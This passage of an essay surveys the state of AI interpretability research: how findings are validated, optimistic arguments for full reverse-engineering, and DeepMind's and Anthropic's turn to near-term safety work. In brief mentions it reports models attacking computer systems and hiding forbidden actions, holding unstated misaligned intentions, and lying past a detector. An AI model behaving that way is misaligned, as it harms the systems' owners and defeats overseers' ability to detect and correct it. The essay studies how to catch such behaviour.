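Validation was weak because researchers could too easily treat a plausible hypothesis as a conclusion. Comparisons with random networks and searches for planted flaws have since made this harder. Méloux and colleagues want to go further by treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. They point to neuroscience, where different groups studied the same question using the same brain data and reached different results.

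### The case for full reverse-engineering

Cammarata gives the most optimistic argument. If neurons are already meaningful parts, researchers can study the network directly instead of first training another network to untangle it. They can follow how neurons connect, watch how they develop during training and use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations. Cammarata says an improved version of the image model InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network whose workings are mostly clear.

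Amodei's optimism rests on the speed of progress. In one year, researchers had learned to identify millions of concepts in a model and trace some of the connections between them. Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems even in very advanced models. Such a scan would not require a complete account of the model, just as doctors can find a tumour without fully understanding the body.

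Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Such commercial interest doesn't help us decide whether the hypothesis is right.

### Two teams change their aims

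Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It had found that very incomplete understanding produced useful results, while near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". The team did not say the larger goal was impossible or that everyone should abandon it. Nanda has been more pessimistic elsewhere. Introducing an interview, Wiblin says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

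The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on which success would be real evidence of progress towards a larger goal. This is partly because it spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders rebuild hidden states more accurately and sparsely, without knowing what a better score would allow anyone to do. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better. The team also warns against trusting proxy tasks too much. For example, a lie detector could do well on a test by recognising sentences like "I should lie now" and still miss lies from a model that doesn't state its intention.

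*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that this approach will push out the search for understanding. Interpretability methods take more effort to use than methods that only read a model's output, and if researchers judge the two against each other, only the work that wins that comparison will survive. The team's approach does leave room for understanding, because a proxy task can be a prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out to be false. But the team advises most researchers to check after about two weeks whether a new direction is working, and some important explanations may take much longer to produce a testable result. A commenter on the team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical value of their theories before inventing them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries,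 but claims that too many researchers already prefer it. Its members disagree about how much of it to do.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that the main focus of Anthropic's team had been a long-term programme "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and generalise.

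Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why, and the models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide. Two of the best-resourced teams in the field are no longer organised mainly around achieving full understanding, although none of this shows that it is impossible.

### Is there a short account that is also faithful?

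One reason to doubt that anyone could fully understand a model is the number of facts it stores. If it stores ten million facts that cannot be derived from one another, an account that predicts all its answers needs at least ten million entries, and better interpretability methods cannot make that list much shorter.

A long account of a model could still be easy to understand. A telephone directory has many entries, but one sentence can explain how to use it. If a model looks up all its facts in the same way, researchers could describe the method once and list the facts in a table. A model with many different methods, each with its own exceptions, would be harder to understand. Nanda mentions "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and some of the evidence fits. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by combining several partial methods, and some models use a simple linear map to retrieve a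 country's capital but not to retrieve a company's chief executive.

Researchers can also describe a model at a higher level and leave out most of the detail, as people do when they describe a glider in the Game of Life without listing the state of every cell. Such a description can work well for some questions. For example, swapping one concept in Claude's hidden states often changes the answer to a two-step question in the expected way. How much detail researchers can safely omit depends on what they want to know. A description that correctly predicted 99.9% of a model's responses would be excellent for most scientific purposes, but over a billion prompts it would be wrong about a million responses, and these could include the dangerous ones that someone wanted to rule out.
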